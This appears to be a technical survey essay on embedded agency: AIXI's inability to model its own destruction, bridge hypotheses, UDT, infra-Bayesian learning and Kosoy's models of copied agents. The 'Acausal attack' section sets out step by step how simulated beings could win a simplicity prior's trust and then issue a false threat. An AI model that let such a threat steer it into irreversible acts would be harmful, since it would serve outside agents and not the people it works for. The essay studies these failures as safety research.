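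Xia's stronger example is the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. A Solomonoff learner would give a fairly high probability to 2 followed by endless zeros, although it has never seen a zero. So it can sometimes predict a permanent blank. Bensinger answers that an agent's data before it jumps off a cliff will be far too messy to wind down so regularly. This is a good answer for sudden accidents, but a weaker one for a robot whose battery is running down, because the robot's readings might fade quite regularly.

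Readers raised similar doubts. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places. If it destroyed one, it could discover that it no longer received data or acted there, and after a few such losses it could presumably learn not to destroy them all. Under *Bridge Collapse*, the commenter V_V wrote that people also start out as intuitive dualists, and revise that view when they see what drugs and injuries do to the mind. V_V thought a smart enough agent would likewise learn a model of itself if that improved its predictions, provided it could learn safely.

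Bensinger wrote in the comments that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and eventually arrive at one. The posts establish that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction as an event in the world. They are less conclusive about how badly it would behave, since an agent that expects a permanent blank with no reward would also avoid the anvil. But to form that expectation, the agent needs some experience that resembles the blank, and a single robot may not survive getting it.

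### Can an agent do without bridges?

The case for dropping bridge hypotheses starts from the same physicalism that led Bensinger to propose them. If the agent is a physical object and comes to understand itself completely, its beliefs about its sensations should become beliefs about particular pieces of matter, leaving nothing for a bridge hypothesis to connect. The designer would also not have to draw a permanent line between two kinds of hypothesis. Such a line might suit one brain but fail after someone moved that brain's visual system onto new hardware.

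Bensinger answers that learning needs one process that delivers evidence and another that holds expectations and revises them in response. Cai's picture of the world would never change without the first, and if the second were missing, colours would come and go without Cai expecting anything. If Cai had both processes but no bridge between them, it would collect data carefully but never use them to change a belief. Bensinger allows that a single process may some day do both jobs, but says he doesn't know what it would look like.

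*Bridge Collapse* also gives an example of a program that treats everything as the same kind of thing. In 1976, a storytelling program called TALE-SPIN produced a story in which Henry Ant slips and falls into a river. The program could represent a fall only as gravity moving a character, as though gravity were a character too, so it inferred that gravity was also in the river. Henry's friend Bill Bird rescued him, but gravity had no friends and could not swim, so the program concluded that gravity drowned. *Bridge Collapse* presents this as the opposite of the mistake made by AIXI, which separates mind from matter so completely that it cannot explain one in terms of the other.

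One reader objected to the line between the agent and the outside world. If an AI were made of gears and pulleys, we might find it convenient to describe some of the gears as processing information inside the agent and the rest as part of the outside world, but the gears themselves would contain no such boundary. The reader argued that the line belongs in the map and not in the territory, so it is suspicious for a theory of agents to start by assuming it.

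Bensinger, who credits Alex Flint with a similar worry, largely agrees that the physical world itself has no such dividing line. He argues that an agent can believe in a single physical world and still use more than one kind of representation to think about it. This answers the charge of dualism. But if the line exists only in the agent's model, someone still has to decide where to draw it, and a description of the physical parts doesn't identify which of them carry the agent's data. A bridge hypothesis specifies which parts do, but doesn't explain what would make that answer correct.

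Demski and Garrabrant later raised a different doubt in MIRI's essay on embedded world-models. If an agent has hypotheses about the universe and a separate bridge connecting them to itself, each hypothesis about the universe describes a world as if from outside. They compare this to what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere, and find it a strange starting point for an agent inside the world. They also don't imagine that babies learn this way.

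### The proposal from updateless decision theory

Bensinger thought only one existing framework might avoid bridges: updateless decision theory (UDT), which several readers had suggested. A UDT agent chooses a complete rule from inputs to actions by considering what would follow, in every universe it cares about, if its program implemented that rule. It does not revise its hypotheses as data arrive. The two robots that chose between left and right without first locating themselves reasoned similarly.

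A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* argued that this removes the need for any bridge hypothesis that is specific to agents. Facts of logic have physical consequences. For example, we can predict from Fermat's Last Theorem that no computer searching for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* will find any for *n* above 2. A program's output is also a fact of logic, so an agent's decision has consequences wherever something physical runs its program. The agent may be unsure whether a particular machine runs that program, but we can be just as unsure whether a machine is running the Fermat search. If the argument is right, working out which program a machine runs is a general problem about computers and mathematics that any capable reasoner has to solve anyway.

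The reply in the same thread was that UDT might settle part of the problem, but that it does not specify the prior over universes or explain how to identify the processes in a universe that are computationally equivalent to the agent. UDT's equation also takes a set of possible inputs as given, so it is unclear what should happen when someone adds a new sensor. The defender thought a preprocessor could turn any sensory data into a standard digital format, and saw no need to handle cases where the boundary of the senses is not fixed in advance.

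They also disagreed about what counts as a solution. The defender thought it was enough to reduce one problem to another that researchers must solve anyway, provided the reduction contained no mistake. The critic did not accept this, because the second problem was still unsolved. Their disagreement was partly about words, but the defender's argument changes the question. The agent now asks where in this universe something is running its program, rather than which physical events are its observations. Neither side gave a rule for answering that, and without one a UDT agent with the complete printout could not tell which actions of which robot depend on its decision.

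In a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Squark made another proposal, to give the agent an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules. The agent would express all its hypotheses in terms of this model. This removes the explicit division between universe and bridge, according to Squark, though the agent still starts with the bridging rules as part of its model.

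### Formal attempts

Near the end of the dialogue, Xia complains that Bensinger has not shown mathematically that simple universes plus simple bridges would make a better prior than Solomonoff's. Bensinger calls this a reasonable worry. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) had already given one formal treatment of embedded agents, but it approached the problem differently.

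According to MIRI's essay, Orseau and Ring define an agent's intelligence in terms of a highly intelligent designer who thinks about the universe from outside and selects an agent to place in it. Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to work out how it should think.

The definition also seems to leave it to the designer to work out the agent's location. A designer who knew the room could give the lamp-side robot a program that just performs a good list of moves. The robot might do very well without any hypothesis about where it is or what its digits mean. Such a definition can be used to compare agents that a designer has already placed, but it does not require an agent to work out its own location, and it provides no method for doing so.

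Soares's 2015 report on realistic world-models set out the task from the agent's point of view and posed two problems. In the problem of induction, an agent has to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it. In the problem of interaction, it has to learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. These are embedded versions of the problems that Solomonoff and Hutter had formalized. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists realistic world-models first among four topics under highly reliable agent designs.

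Solomonoff's learner looks for a program that prints the digits it observes, and that program need not include the learner. If the universe is required to compute the agent, the robot has to reject any model of the room that leaves out its own computer. A learner that considers only programs below a time limit then has no hypotheses left, since by Soares's earlier argument the world that contains it always runs for longer than the limit.

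Soares discusses attempts to formalize the two problems and the difficulties they run into, and does not present a finished theory. One difficulty is how to score a predictor. If the learner is outside the world, its total loss over *T* ticks is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_t(d_t)$$

where *d*ₜ is the digit the environment prints at tick *t* and *p*ₜ is the probability distribution the learner had announced for it. Both are given as part of the set-up. For a robot made of cells in a grid, there is only the grid. To calculate the loss, one first has to specify which cells hold the digit and which hold the prediction, and how to read a probability from a pattern of bright and dark. That is a bridge rule, and this time the person keeping score has to supply it. The same robot could get a good or a bad score depending on which cells that person reads.

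## What infra-Bayesian learning solves and what it leaves out, 2020–2021

After Soares's report, researchers first made progress on the robot's other difficulty, its lack of a hypothesis that describes the whole room. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proposed hypotheses that describe some features of the world and make no claim about the rest. A world far too complex to predict in full may still have simple regularities that a learner could find and use. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel extended this approach from prediction to action and called it infra-Bayesianism.

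### A law for half the bits

Kosoy usually explains the idea with an infinite sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the learner could compute. Ideally, the learner would predict the even bits and not try to predict the odd ones.

A Bayesian learner can fail to do this, because each of its hypotheses must assign a probability to every bit. Suppose it has two hypotheses with equal weight, and the odd bits so far have all happened to be 1.

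| | Even bits | Odd bits | Probability of one even bit (0) and one odd bit (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | always 0 | 1 with probability 1/10 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis B | fair coin | fair coin | 0.25 |

Hypothesis A predicts the even bits perfectly, but each pair of bits shifts the odds towards Hypothesis B by a factor of 2.5. After ten pairs, the odds favor Hypothesis B by about 9,500 to one. If the odd bits continue this way, the learner will keep assigning a probability of about 1/2 to the next even bit being 1, even though every even bit so far has been 0.

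Kosoy described this failure in a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A learner could avoid it by weighing its models of the even bits separately from its models of the odd bits, so that the odd bits could not affect its beliefs about the even ones. But the designer would have to know in advance where to divide the data, and some regularities do not divide it by position. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, the observations are digits from 0 to 3 and the next digit is always odd. This rules out 0 and 2 but does not determine how likely 1 is compared with 3.

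The harm from a wrong list of hypotheses depends on the data. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner that assumes it is watching tosses of a single coin, with every bias equally likely. After *s* heads in *n* tosses, it gives heads a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. If heads and tails alternate, this probability approaches 1/2, which is as good as any fixed bias could be.

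But suppose the tosses come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses, five of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3 just before eight tails. After fifteen tosses, it gives tails a probability of 11/17 just before sixteen heads. At the end of every block it favors the wrong side for the next toss, and its estimate never settles.

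### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. If there are two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45 in Kosoy's example on AXRP. The agent does not consider any value in the interval more likely than another, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

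For the bit sequence, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 becomes the set of all distributions under which this holds with probability 1. The odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses in some of these distributions, all 1 in others, and uncomputable in others.

An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected utility to maximise. Infra-Bayesianism instead takes the lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

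$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

Here *π* is a policy, *M* is the credal set and *U* is the agent's utility. Appel and Kosoy published the theory under their online names, Diffractor and Vanessa. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes an imaginary opponent, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set.

Suppose that before each bit the robot can pass or bet on the bit's value, winning 1 unit if right and losing 1 if wrong. With the credal set for the even bits, it can guarantee itself 5 units over ten bits by betting on 0 at each of the five even bits and passing on the odd ones, where the worst case of any bet is a loss. The Bayesian learner that has settled on Hypothesis B expects to gain nothing from any bet, so it has no reason to make the bets that earn those 5 units.

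The guarantee holds if the set contains the true environment. The robot therefore still needs a true hypothesis, but the hypothesis no longer has to be complete.

Filan asked Kosoy whether averaging over the distributions in the set would give the same result. Kosoy replied that an average is a single distribution, so the learner would be an ordinary Bayesian again. If such a learner treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses but only a third of them are ones, its prior gives zero probability to the kind of sequence it is seeing, and the usual convergence theorems no longer apply. On AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because they can only work with hypotheses of low complexity.

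The worst-case rule guarantees very little when the credal set is loose. If the robot's set fixes the even bits but also allows that placing a bet will short-circuit its battery, the robot will not bet on any bit. The set has to be definite about anything that could matter to the decision, and in a realistic room this may take much more detail than describing the bit sequence.

The robot can also hold several credal sets *M*₁, *M*₂, … with prior weights *ζ*₁, *ζ*₂, …, in which case the value of a policy is

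$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu \in M_i} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

Several of these sets can contain the true distribution at once, whereas at most one of several complete hypotheses that make different predictions can be correct. For example, one set might describe the even bits and another how each odd bit depends on its neighbours.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also gives an example in which a Bayesian loses money. Bob considers two independent yes-or-no questions and gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 for each. Omega, a very good predictor of both the answers and Bob's bets, chooses which question to ask him. Bob gains $1.10 if he bets correctly and loses $1 if he does not, so the bet looks to him to be worth 5 cents. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in all other cases Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong.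 His expected result is

$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

Bob could foresee this only if he believed that his bet somehow changes the answer. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case, betting leads to a loss, so she declines.

### Learning and changing one's mind

The 2017 paper uses a kind of betting market to prove that a forecaster can learn with incomplete hypotheses. Each hypothesis has its own gamblers, who bet against the forecast when it is outside the hypothesis's credal set. These bets make money if the hypothesis is true. The forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. If the forecast stayed away from a true hypothesis's set, that hypothesis's gamblers would exceed this limit, so the forecast has to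 approach the set.

Kosoy shows that, for any countable list of credal sets, some forecaster does this with probability one for every set on the list that contains the true distribution. In the bit example, the forecast probability that the next even bit is 0 tends to one, regardless of the odd bits. The result is weaker than the corresponding Bayesian theorem for the realizable case because, roughly, the designer has to choose in advance how far into the future the forecasts should be reliable.

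When an agent must act and not only predict, the worst-case rule can also make it abandon its own plans. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty about whether its environment is Copy or Reverse Heads.

| Coin | Agent says | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
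| heads | heads | 1 | 0 |
| heads | tails | 0 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the policy of always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. The policy of naming the side that the coin shows has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" however the coin lands. But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates each distribution in the ordinary way, both answers have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to keep to the plan.

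The solution is for the agent to remember how likely the coin was to land heads, and what it could have expected to earn if the coin had landed tails. Since it would have said "tails" in that case, this amount is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The calculation after the coin lands heads is then:

- "Tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads.
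- "Heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

These are the same totals as before the toss, so the agent still says "tails". Kosoy and Appel call a set of distributions with this extra information an infradistribution, and treat credal sets as the simplest case. Kosoy told Filan that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form. The new work included connecting the rule to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards.

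The theory also applies to environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor called Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent cannot compute the prediction, so its credal set allows for any prediction. The hypothesis also assigns infinite utility to outcomes in which the prediction is false.

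No observation will contradict this assumption, bizarre as it sounds, as long as Omega predicts correctly. A false prediction is never the worst case, so the agent compares a million dollars for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both. Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that the method does not cover every problem of this type. It can fail if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

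### Four cells and no bridge

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis still takes a policy and returns a set of distributions over histories of the agent's own actions and observations. A theory of the lamp, the tiles and the wires needs a bridge hypothesis to fit this format. Diffractor and Vanessa did not claim to have solved this problem, and they listed embedded agency among the theory's more speculative applications.

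As an illustration, suppose that four cells in a row hold the digits 1, 1, 0 and 0 and never change. The robot knows this, and it knows that its camera reads one of the cells, but not which one. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities that it is reading each cell, then

$$P(\text{reads } 1) = p_1 + p_2$$

If the robot gives equal credence to the four locations, its chance of reading a 1 is 1/2. Under Knightian uncertainty about its location, it has to allow for every assignment of probabilities to the four, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. It would then turn down a bet on either digit, however good the odds, because in the worst case it is certain to lose.

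The robot could make the same prediction if it knew nothing about the cells. Even if 999 cells held a 1 and only one held a 0, the interval would still run from 0 to 1. Its knowledge of the room would help only if all the cells held the same digit.

Data can help for a while. If the robot reads a 1, it can rule out the last two cells, and it will correctly predict more ones as long as it stays put. But after a move one cell to the right, it will read a 1 if it started at the first cell and a 0 if it started at the second, so the interval is again from 0 to 1.

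A smaller credal set would give a more useful answer. If each location has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of reading a 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. But the robot would need a rule for choosing those limits, and philosophers of self-location disagree about such rules. The robot could also treat each location as a separate hypothesis with its own prior weight, but then it would need a rule for setting the weights.

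Credal sets also allow the bridge to be incomplete. A hypothesis might require the digit to be 1 whenever the lamp is lit and the camera points at it, and leave everything else open. Such a hypothesis is easier to write than a full account of the camera, but it still has to specify which object is the camera and which voltage represents a 1.

### The failures that Kosoy and Appel attribute to bridges

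In 2021, Kosoy and Appel argued that adding bridges to hypotheses causes several further problems. Their main target was AIXI, but the argument also applies to infra-Bayesian learners whose hypotheses are about actions and observations.

The simplest problem is that a bridge makes a hypothesis longer. In an example from *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a program that simulates the whole Earth to predict what one person will type next also has to pick out that person. Kosoy and Appel think this weakens the case for a simplicity prior. We expect the world to follow simple laws, but this gives us no reason to expect a simple bridge.

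They add that describing a link between observations and a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard as describing a link between observations and a computer. A Cartesian robot therefore starts out considering it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the computer. They concede that the bridge is short compared with a full description of the universe's state. This objection depends on a prior that penalises length. A learner with a different prior would still need a bridge, but would not necessarily give a long one a low weight.

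The towel over the camera is also a problem about the prior. Suppose adding "when every pixel is black" to a hypothesis about pixels takes 10 bits, and the strange new physics takes another 10. The modified hypothesis then has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. If it predicts a disaster with a loss of a billion units, the robot has a reason to give up as many as about a thousand units to keep towels away from its camera. The same exception would have far less weight in a hypothesis about particles, which would have to specify where the camera is. If that took as many bits as Hutter's estimate for locating a person, this alone would reduce the weight by a factor of 2¹¹¹.

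In the Cartesian version, the bridge already describes the camera, so an exception can mention the camera's pixels without describing the camera again. One could forbid the physical part of a hypothesis from mentioning pixels, as Bensinger's division into a world and a bridge suggests. The robot could then no longer conclude that a towel changes the laws of physics, but it might still conclude that a towel changes the bridge.

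The problem with origins does not depend on the prior. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot favor a theory for explaining that existence. Suppose that under one theory a factory makes robots like ours every day, while under another such robots appear by accident once in a billion years. If both theories predict the same digits after the robot is switched on, the data never change the odds between them. Kosoy and Appel compare this with evolution, which explains our existence and also helps us predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

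Kosoy went further in the interview with Filan and said that events before the agent existed are not defined in the Cartesian framework. This seems too strong, since a program that simulates the universe from its beginning and then prints the robot's digits does include a past. The robot could use such a program to learn about evolution from fossils and bacteria, but it could not give the program credit for explaining why there is a robot at all. Whether an agent should give such credit is controversial, as the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment shows.

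### Acausal attack

The strangest of the failures involves simulation hypotheses. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, whose writer is sceptical, the idea goes back to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, who argued that the prior used in Solomonoff induction may be "malign". Kosoy and Appel speak of an acausal attack, because the attacker and the victim may be in different universes with no physical connection. *summary of the acausal attack issue for aixi* describes how it would work:

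1. A universe with simple laws produces intelligent beings who want to influence what our robot does. They choose two places in their universe that take few bits to describe, one for input and one for output.
2. One of the robot's hypotheses is a program that simulates their universe, puts the robot's data into the input place and reads the next digit from the output place.
3. The beings watch the input place. When data like the robot's appear there, they write accurate predictions at the output place, so the robot has no reason to reject this program.
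4. At a moment of their choice, they write a false prediction, for example that a disaster will occur unless the robot does what they want.

The honest hypothesis has to describe our universe and the bridge to the robot's camera, with a total length of ℓ(*U*) + ℓ(*B*). The attackers' hypothesis has to describe their universe *U*′ and the two places *B*′. It does not have to include the complicated bridge to the camera, because the attackers work this out for themselves during the simulation. The attack can succeed if

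$$\ell(U') + \ell(B') < \ell(U) + \ell(B)$$

If the difference is 100 bits, the robot will consider the attackers' hypothesis 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the honest one. It could find out that a prediction is false by waiting, but by then it may have done something irreversible. And if it obeys the threat, it never finds out whether the disaster would have occurred.

One objection is that simple universes are far outnumbered by the complicated universes that attackers in them might target, so any particular target should be fairly safe. The post replies that a universe in which someone is about to run a powerful agent is an unusually attractive target. A commenter adds that the attackers don't need to pick a target in advance, since they could infer from the incoming data which universe they are dealing with. Neither reply includes an estimate of how many bits it would take to describe a universe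 of successful attackers.

Another objection is that this is not really an attack, because if a sound prior implies that the robot is probably in a simulation, the robot should take this seriously, and so should we. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* records a partial move away from this view. In Kosoy's view, the problem is that we and the robot can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, because the robot's prior gives a special role to its own observations.

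The attack requires a prior that favours short programs and a list of hypotheses broad enough to include whole inhabited universes. A learner that considers only environments with a few dozen states has no attackers among its hypotheses. Credal sets provide no obvious protection, because an infra-Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior also gives more weight to short hypotheses.

### How much the extra bits matter

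Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that the bridge's complexity counts against the learner only once. If the bridge adds 1,000 bits to the true hypothesis, it adds at most 1,000 bits to the bound on the learner's total logarithmic loss, no matter how long the learner runs. Each prediction that gives the actual outcome a probability below 1/2 adds more than one bit of loss, so the extra 1,000 bits can account for fewer than 1,000 such mistakes. That would be a small number for a learner predicting years of camera data.

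Kosoy and Appel give several reasons to reject this reply. A practical learner also has to spend computing time on each hypothesis, and may need to test many more of them as the descriptions get longer. The amount of data needed could also grow faster than the description length. As an example, they cite Russo and Van Roy's regret bound for a learner that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Regret is how much the learner loses compared with always making the best choice. According to Kosoy and Appel, the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the entropy, which measures the learner's initial uncertainty in bits.

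The usual form of the bound does not clearly support this. It says that total regret after *T* choices is at most √(Γ*HT*), where *H* is the entropy of the best choice and Γ measures how much regret the learner accepts for the information it gains. The average regret per choice is then below *ε* once

$$T \geq \frac{\Gamma H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

which is proportional to *H*, not to its square. One would get a square if Γ also grew in proportion to *H*, as it can in some problems.

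The password game is more convincing. An agent can try to enter an *n*-digit password as often as it likes, but it is rewarded only if every digit is right. A password of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities, so the agent will need about 524,000 attempts on average. A Bayesian predictor does very well during this time because it keeps predicting that the next attempt will fail, which is almost always right. If it starts with equal probabilities for all the passwords, its total loss by the time the agent succeeds is exactly 20 bits. The prediction bound holds even though the agent typically makes hundreds of thousands of attempts without a reward.

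This applies to any learner with no advance information about the password, whatever its prior over other matters. But learning a bridge may not be like guessing a password. If the robot gets 19 digits right and one wrong, it can't learn from the failed attempt which digit is wrong. A nearly correct account of a camera, however, usually gives nearly correct predictions, and the robot can improve it one piece at a time. In the room with two robots, three ticks of data were enough to settle both the location and the translation.

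The most serious reply is that the bound limits the total logarithmic loss but not the harm a rare mistake can do. Once the learner has eliminated the hypotheses that predict badly, the remaining ones may agree about almost everything, so telling them apart could take a long time. If one of them is the product of an attack, it can predict correctly for years and be wrong only when a mistake matters most.

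A learner could be designed to decline to predict when its plausible hypotheses disagree. But if the honest hypothesis is 500 bits longer than the attackers', the learner would have to treat odds of 2⁵⁰⁰ to one against as plausible, and with such a low threshold it might hardly ever make a prediction. This objection depends on the simplicity prior in the same way as the attack itself, so it is only as strong as the case that dangerous hypotheses have shorter descriptions than honest ones.

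Kosoy also told Filan that some Cartesian agents might find a way around these problems on their own. AIXI could not do this by looking for its own program in the world, because it is uncomputable and has no finite source code. But an agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of its own source code there, and could then hypothesize that it is located wherever the universe runs that code. Kosoy was unsure how far this would go, and thought that an agent designed to reason this way from the start would still have some advantages.

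## Agents that can be copied

The learning theories described so far assume that a robot has one future. If a machine in the room duplicates the robot together with its memory, the robot has several successors, each of which remembers being the original. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote about the difficulty of saying what subjective probability means when someone can copy and modify minds, a puzzle he called the anthropic trilemma. Kosoy later proposed that infra-Bayesianism solves it, and built a small model of copied learning agents to show how.

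The model starts from a selection effect. Suppose 1,000 robots each look at a lamp that is lit with probability 1/10, and the machine turns every robot that sees the light into ten. About 100 robots see the light and become 1,000, while the other 900 are not copied. About 53 per cent of the resulting 1,900 robots therefore remember seeing the light. If this happens at every tick, a robot picked at random from a much later population will remember a lamp that was lit more than half the time, although the probability is still 1/10.

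### A transition rule with several successors

A Markov decision process is the standard simple model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set *S* of states, a finite set *A* of actions and a transition rule

$$T: A \times S \to \Delta(S)$$

where Δ(*S*) is the set of probability distributions over states. Given the current state and the chosen action, the rule supplies the probability of each possible next state.

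Kosoy's anthropic Markov decision process changes only the output of the rule:

$$T: A \times S \to \Delta(S^*)$$

Here *S*\* is the set of finite strings of states, and each state in a string belongs to a separate successor of the robot. If the string is *s*₀*s*₁, the robot has become two robots, one in each state. An empty string means the robot has no successor. Since the order of the robots does not matter, Kosoy later replaced the string with a count of the successors in each state.

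All the robots follow the same policy, and each remembers its own past states and actions. Even if they know the transition rule exactly and the physical environment is fully realizable, a Bayesian learner may have no correct hypothesis about its own observations. This problem differs from the one that originally motivated infra-Bayesianism.

### Two states and one action

Kosoy first illustrated this with two states and a single action. A robot in *s*₀ becomes one robot in *s*₁, and a robot in *s*₁ becomes two robots, one in each state. The population starts with one robot in *s*₀.

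| Step | What the robots remember | Share whose history begins *s*₀*s*₁*s*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s*₀ | – |
| 1 | *s*₀*s*₁ | – |
| 2 | *s*₀*s*₁*s*₀; *s*₀*s*₁*s*₁ | 1/2 |
| 3 | *s*₀*s*₁*s*₀*s*₁; *s*₀*s*₁*s*₁*s*₀; *s*₀*s*₁*s*₁*s*₁ | 2/3 |

The share rises between steps 2 and 3 because the robot that remembers *s*₀*s*₁*s*₁ has two successors and the other robot has only one.

A Bayesian hypothesis about the robot's observations has to give a single probability to the third state being *s*₁. This probability must be 1/2 to match the robots at step 2 and 2/3 to match the robots at step 3. In an ordinary environment, nothing that happens at step 3 can change the probability of what happened at step 2. Kosoy calls this property causality, and copying breaks it. She worried that the apparent probabilities might keep shifting, so the world would always look too complicated for the robots to have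 learned yet.

Kosoy then corrected herself, because in this example the shifts die out. The share goes from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/5, 5/8 and 8/13, and settles at about 0.618. She found that a single Bayesian description exists whenever there is one action and a finite number of states that communicate, meaning a robot in any state can eventually have descendants in any other.

To construct it, let *M*ₛₜ be the expected number of successors in state *t* that a robot in state *s* has after one step. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, implies that there is a list of positive numbers *η*, unique except for its scale, and a growth factor *λ* such that

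$$\sum_t M_{st}\,\eta_t = \lambda\,\eta_s \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The number *η*ₛ measures how many descendants a robot in state *s* will have in the long run, compared with robots in other states. A robot from a late population will remember moving from *s* to *t* with probability

$$P(t \mid s) = \frac{M_{st}\,\eta_t}{\sum_{t'} M_{st'}\,\eta_{t'}}$$

so successors with many descendants count for more.

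In the two-state example, the equations are *λη*₀ = *η*₁ and *λη*₁ = *η*₀ + *η*₁. Together they give *λ*² = *λ* + 1, so *λ* is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and *η*₁ is 1.618 times *η*₀. It follows that

$$P(s_1 \mid s_1) = \frac{1.618}{1 + 1.618} \approx 0.618$$

Only half of the successors of a robot in *s*₁ are in *s*₁, but late robots remember staying there about 62 per cent of the time. A Bayesian learner can learn this frequency the way it would learn the bias of a coin. The most recent steps in each robot's memory do not fit it exactly, because they have not yet affected the number of descendants, but in a long history they barely change the overall frequency.

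### When later actions change the odds

Kosoy's second example gives the robots a choice of three actions, again with two states.

| Action | Effect on a robot in *s*₀ | Effect on a robot in *s*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | becomes two robots in *s*₀ | stays one robot in *s*₁ |
| *b* | stays one robot in *s*₀ | becomes two robots in *s*₁ |
| *c* | becomes one robot, in *s*₀ or *s*₁ with probability 1/2 each | the same |

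Let the policy *π*ₐ alternate *c* and *a*, and let *π*_b alternate *c* and *b*. Suppose 1,000 robots begin in *s*₀ and follow *π*ₐ. After action *c*, about 500 are in *s*₀ and 500 in *s*₁. Action *a* then doubles the number in *s*₀ to about 1,000. About two thirds of the 1,500 robots now remember that *c* put them in *s*₀.

This fraction stays the same from then on. The next *c* sends every robot to *s*₀ or *s*₁ with equal probability, wherever it was before, so from that point both groups multiply at the same rate. If the robots follow *π*_b instead, it is the 500 robots in *s*₁ that double, and only a third of the population remembers landing in *s*₀. Weighting each result of *c* by the number of robots it leads to gives the same answers:

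$$\text{under } \pi_a:\ \frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2}{\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 1}=\frac23 \qquad\qquad \text{under } \pi_b:\ \frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2}=\frac13$$

The chance of finding oneself in *s*₀ after *c* depends on what one does afterwards, even though the physical probability is always 1/2 and no signal travels back in time. The Perron–Frobenius method still works for each fixed policy, but the probabilities it gives depend on the policy. An ordinary hypothesis, by contrast, must predict an observation from the past alone.

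This makes the problem resemble Newcomb's problem and others like it, in which the environment can simulate what the agent will do later and make the agent's present situation better or worse accordingly (AXRP, 2021).

The dependence on later actions can lead a Bayesian robot to choose badly. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit whenever *c* puts it in *s*₀ and 0.1 whenever it performs *b*, and its copies remember what it earned. Late robots will remember earning about 0.67 per round under *π*ₐ and 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 under *π*_b. A robot that has always followed *π*_b has learned that *c* leads to *s*₀ a third of the time. If it takes this to be a fact about *c*, it expects only 0.33 from switching to *a*, so it keeps choosing *b*.

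A more flexible Bayesian robot could suppose that the result of *c* depends on the previous action. This hypothesis would predict well for robots that stick to *a* or *b* for long stretches, even though it is wrong about the cause. For the general case, Kosoy therefore says only that Bayesian agents "most probably" cannot learn Newcomb-like environments of this type, whereas she says infra-Bayesian agents are known to be able to.

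### Guessing the policy

Her infra-Bayesian hypothesis uses Nirvana, a state of maximal reward that the agent enters if a prediction about the agent turns out to be false. In the earlier treatment of Newcomb's problem, this reward was infinite. Here rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent receives 1 at every step in Nirvana.

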